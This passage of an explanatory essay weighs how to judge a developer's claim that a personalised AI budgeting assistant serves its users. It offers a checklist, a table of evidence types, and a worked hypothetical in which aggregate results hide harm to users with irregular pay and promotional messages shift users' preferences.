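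The paper argues that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than saying what they would want for themselves. The paper also accepts that a single score can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

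For a general assistant, they suggest starting from the idea of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume that it knows a user's preferences, or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another. When options are hard to compare, it would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It would pay attention to the values behind her requests and respect other people's interests. A budgeting assistant that met these standards would tell Dana about the cost of her card debt and ask Eli about his withdrawals, whether or not their choices were coherent.

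But somebody has to write the standards. A company could define its product as a companion meant to keep people company all evening, and the product could meet that standard extremely well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. They also suggest that developers deciding whose judgements of harm to use could give priority to the people most directly affected, who tend to know most about it. By the same reasoning, people with irregular pay should help decide how a budgeting assistant treats withdrawals. They don't claim to have a definitive set of standards, and the ones they suggest are vague. For example, "respecting a person's values" could justify reminding Dana about her debt every week or mentioning it only once.

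All four approaches support telling Dana about her debt and asking Eli what he is doing. They differ over what to do if Dana understands the cost and still wants to save. A deferential company and one that followed Lange's duty of good faith would both move the money. Sunstein's presumption also favours respecting her choice, because $18 a year per $100 is not a disastrous cost, but it might not if she were about to lose her home. On the role-based view, the answer depends on what we want budgeting assistants to be responsible for.

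### Judging a developer's claim

Someone who has to assess a claim that a personalised system benefits its users can begin with four questions.

1. Is the developer claiming to predict what users choose, to give them what they want, to make them better off, or to have the authority to act for them?
2. Does its evidence support that particular claim?
3. Do the results hold for different groups of users, including those whose choices look inconsistent?
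4. Did users agree to what the system does, and does the developer profit from it in ways that conflict with their interests?

The table covers the second question.

| Evidence | What the developer may say | What it still can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Passed coherence test | A single ranking fits the choices tested | The ranking is the user's own, or satisfying it is good for her |
| Out-of-sample prediction | The system predicts her choices in situations like those tested | She would endorse those choices, or benefits from them |
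| Informed endorsement | She wants this, knowing the main consequences, and has agreed to it | She is better off, or her consent covers other actions and later versions |
| Measured outcomes | The product improved the measured outcome, on average, compared with a stated alternative | Every user benefited, the measure covers all of welfare, or the system may act without consent |
| Stability without the system's influence | The system didn't produce the preference | The preference is informed, free from the effects of deprivation, or good for her |

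Developers can easily mistake evidence that a model fits its users better for evidence that it benefits them. In a passage about the benefits of personalisation, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised language models on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. Such scores show a better fit but don't measure how users fare.

Suppose the company behind the budgeting assistant says that the assistant "learns your financial preferences and improves your financial well-being", and offers five pieces of evidence.

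The assistant gives each possible use of money a single score, so every user's learned preferences were bound to pass the test for cycles, and passing it adds no evidence of coherence.

The assistant correctly predicts 88% of transfers that it didn't see in training. This is informative only if a simple rule, such as predicting the same transfers as last month, does worse. If the rule gets 70%, the company may say that it has learned something about how its users move money.

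*Endorsement.* The company showed 2,000 users a summary of their automatic transfers, including interest and fees, and asked whether they wanted to continue. Of these, 1,500 (75%) said yes, but nobody has agreed to a lock on their savings. The company has good grounds to continue the transfers for those 1,500 and should switch them off for the other 500. It also needs to ask everyone who didn't see the summary.

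The company gave automatic transfers to a randomly chosen half of 10,000 new users and left the other half to make their own. It then counted how many in each group were overdrawn in a typical month.

| Users | Own transfers | Automatic transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pay (80% of users) | 10% | 7% |
| Irregular pay (20% of users) | 20% | 26% |
| All users | 12% | 10.8% |

The overall figure improved, but people with irregular pay were overdrawn more often. With 1,000 of them in each half of the trial, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that published only the bottom row would be reporting harm to people like Eli as a benefit.

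*Stability.* Before joining, 58% of users with card debt said they would rather pay it off than build up savings. After six months of messages promoting a partner bank's savings account, 35% said so. In a randomly chosen group that didn't receive the messages, the figure was 56%. The messages therefore produced most of the change, and at the interest rates Dana faces, the change costs users money. The bank also pays the company for each new account, which creates a conflict of interest that Lange's duty of loyalty forbids the company to act on.

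The company can claim that automatic transfers made overdrafts less common among users with steady pay, and that most users who saw the results wanted to keep the transfers. It should not claim to improve its users' financial well-being, because it made overdrafts more common for one group and persuaded others to put off paying expensive debts. It should stop promoting the savings account to people with card debt. It should also leave Eli's savings unlocked, and it can ask when he gets paid if it wants to help him.
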